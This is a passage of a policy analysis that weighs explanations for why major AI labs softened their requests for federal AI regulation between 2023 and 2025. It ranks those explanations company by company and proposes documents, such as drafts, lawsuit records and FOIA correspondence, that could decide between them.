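Researchers could instead ask whether the labs most dependent on federal contracts moved furthest. xAI has no baseline from early 2023, which leaves five companies. If two of them depended heavily on the government and those two moved most, the match would still have a one in ten probability of occurring by chance, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. A larger study of companies that answered both the 2023 and 2025 consultations could test whether government contractors in general softened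 their requests more than other firms, but it would provide less evidence about why any particular lab softened its own.

### Ranking the explanations for each company

The rankings below are judgments based on dates and documents. They cover the change between 2023 and 2025 unless the table mentions another year.

| Company | Best supported | Also plausible | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support never firm, closely followed by commercial growth | Goodwill for the move to voluntary federal testing; revised views for 2026 | DeepSeek's release |
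| Anthropic | Revised views | Commercial growth; the altered question | Goodwill |
| Google | The altered question, together with the growth of state bills | Commercial interests, which were already strong in 2023 | Revised views |
| Meta | The altered question and goodwill, for its new framing | Competition with China | Revised views |
| Microsoft | Too little evidence to rank | | |
| xAI | No baseline to explain | | |

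For OpenAI, the first two explanations are hard to separate. A company that never decided which rules it would accept will notice the costs when a bill appears, and those costs will be higher if it has grown. Licensing was company policy in 2023, which counts against the harshest reading, that Altman was only telling senators what they wanted to hear. We rank goodwill third because it can explain only what happened after the election. We rank departures below goodwill because no public document shows that the people who left had shaped OpenAI's requests to government. Revised views explain March 2025 poorly, because OpenAI then argued mainly from competition and conflicting state laws, not from anything it had learned about testing.

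Anthropic has a better case that its views changed, because it had forecast in its August 2024 letter to Newsom that prescriptive rules might start to make sense in two or three years. On 30 November 2026, Amodei called on governments to set rules for highly capable systems and require suitable protection before their launch, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). This roughly matches the timing of the forecast. But the forecast also benefited Anthropic by letting it put off costly rules while it grew.

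The same announcement fits poorly with a simple theory of investor pressure. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, yet it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the shares were up 8 percent, so investors did not obviously object. But one postponement of at least six weeks doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a longer one, and investors may have had other reasons to buy.

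Google and Meta changed their positions less, so there is less to explain. Meta mostly gave new reasons for defending open models, as both the goodwill explanation and the changed-question explanation predict.

### Documents that would separate the explanations

Drafts of OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint* and its March 2025 letter would be the most useful evidence. If a draft from before the election already made federal testing voluntary, seeking the Trump administration's goodwill would be a poor explanation for the change. That explanation would be much stronger if staff removed compulsory tests soon after Trump won. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the case could make some internal documents public.

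Records of OpenAI's internal discussion of SB 1047 would help explain the earlier change. Evidence that the company had estimated the cost of a federal version and was ready to support it would suggest that its objection to state rules was sincere. The names of those who argued for and against the bill would show whether staff departures contributed to the change.

The emails in the California case show that Amodei gave the department the same two objections in private as in public. Researchers have no similar evidence for Anthropic's requests on testing. As a listed company, Anthropic must now tell investors about material risks to its business. If it described compulsory tests as a serious threat to revenue while asking Congress for them, its support would be costly and therefore more credible.

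Correspondence between the labs and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, could show whether anyone linked policy requests to contracts or permits. The easiest step is to read Microsoft's full response to the RFI, which is already public, and check whether the company still mentioned the licence it had proposed in 2023.
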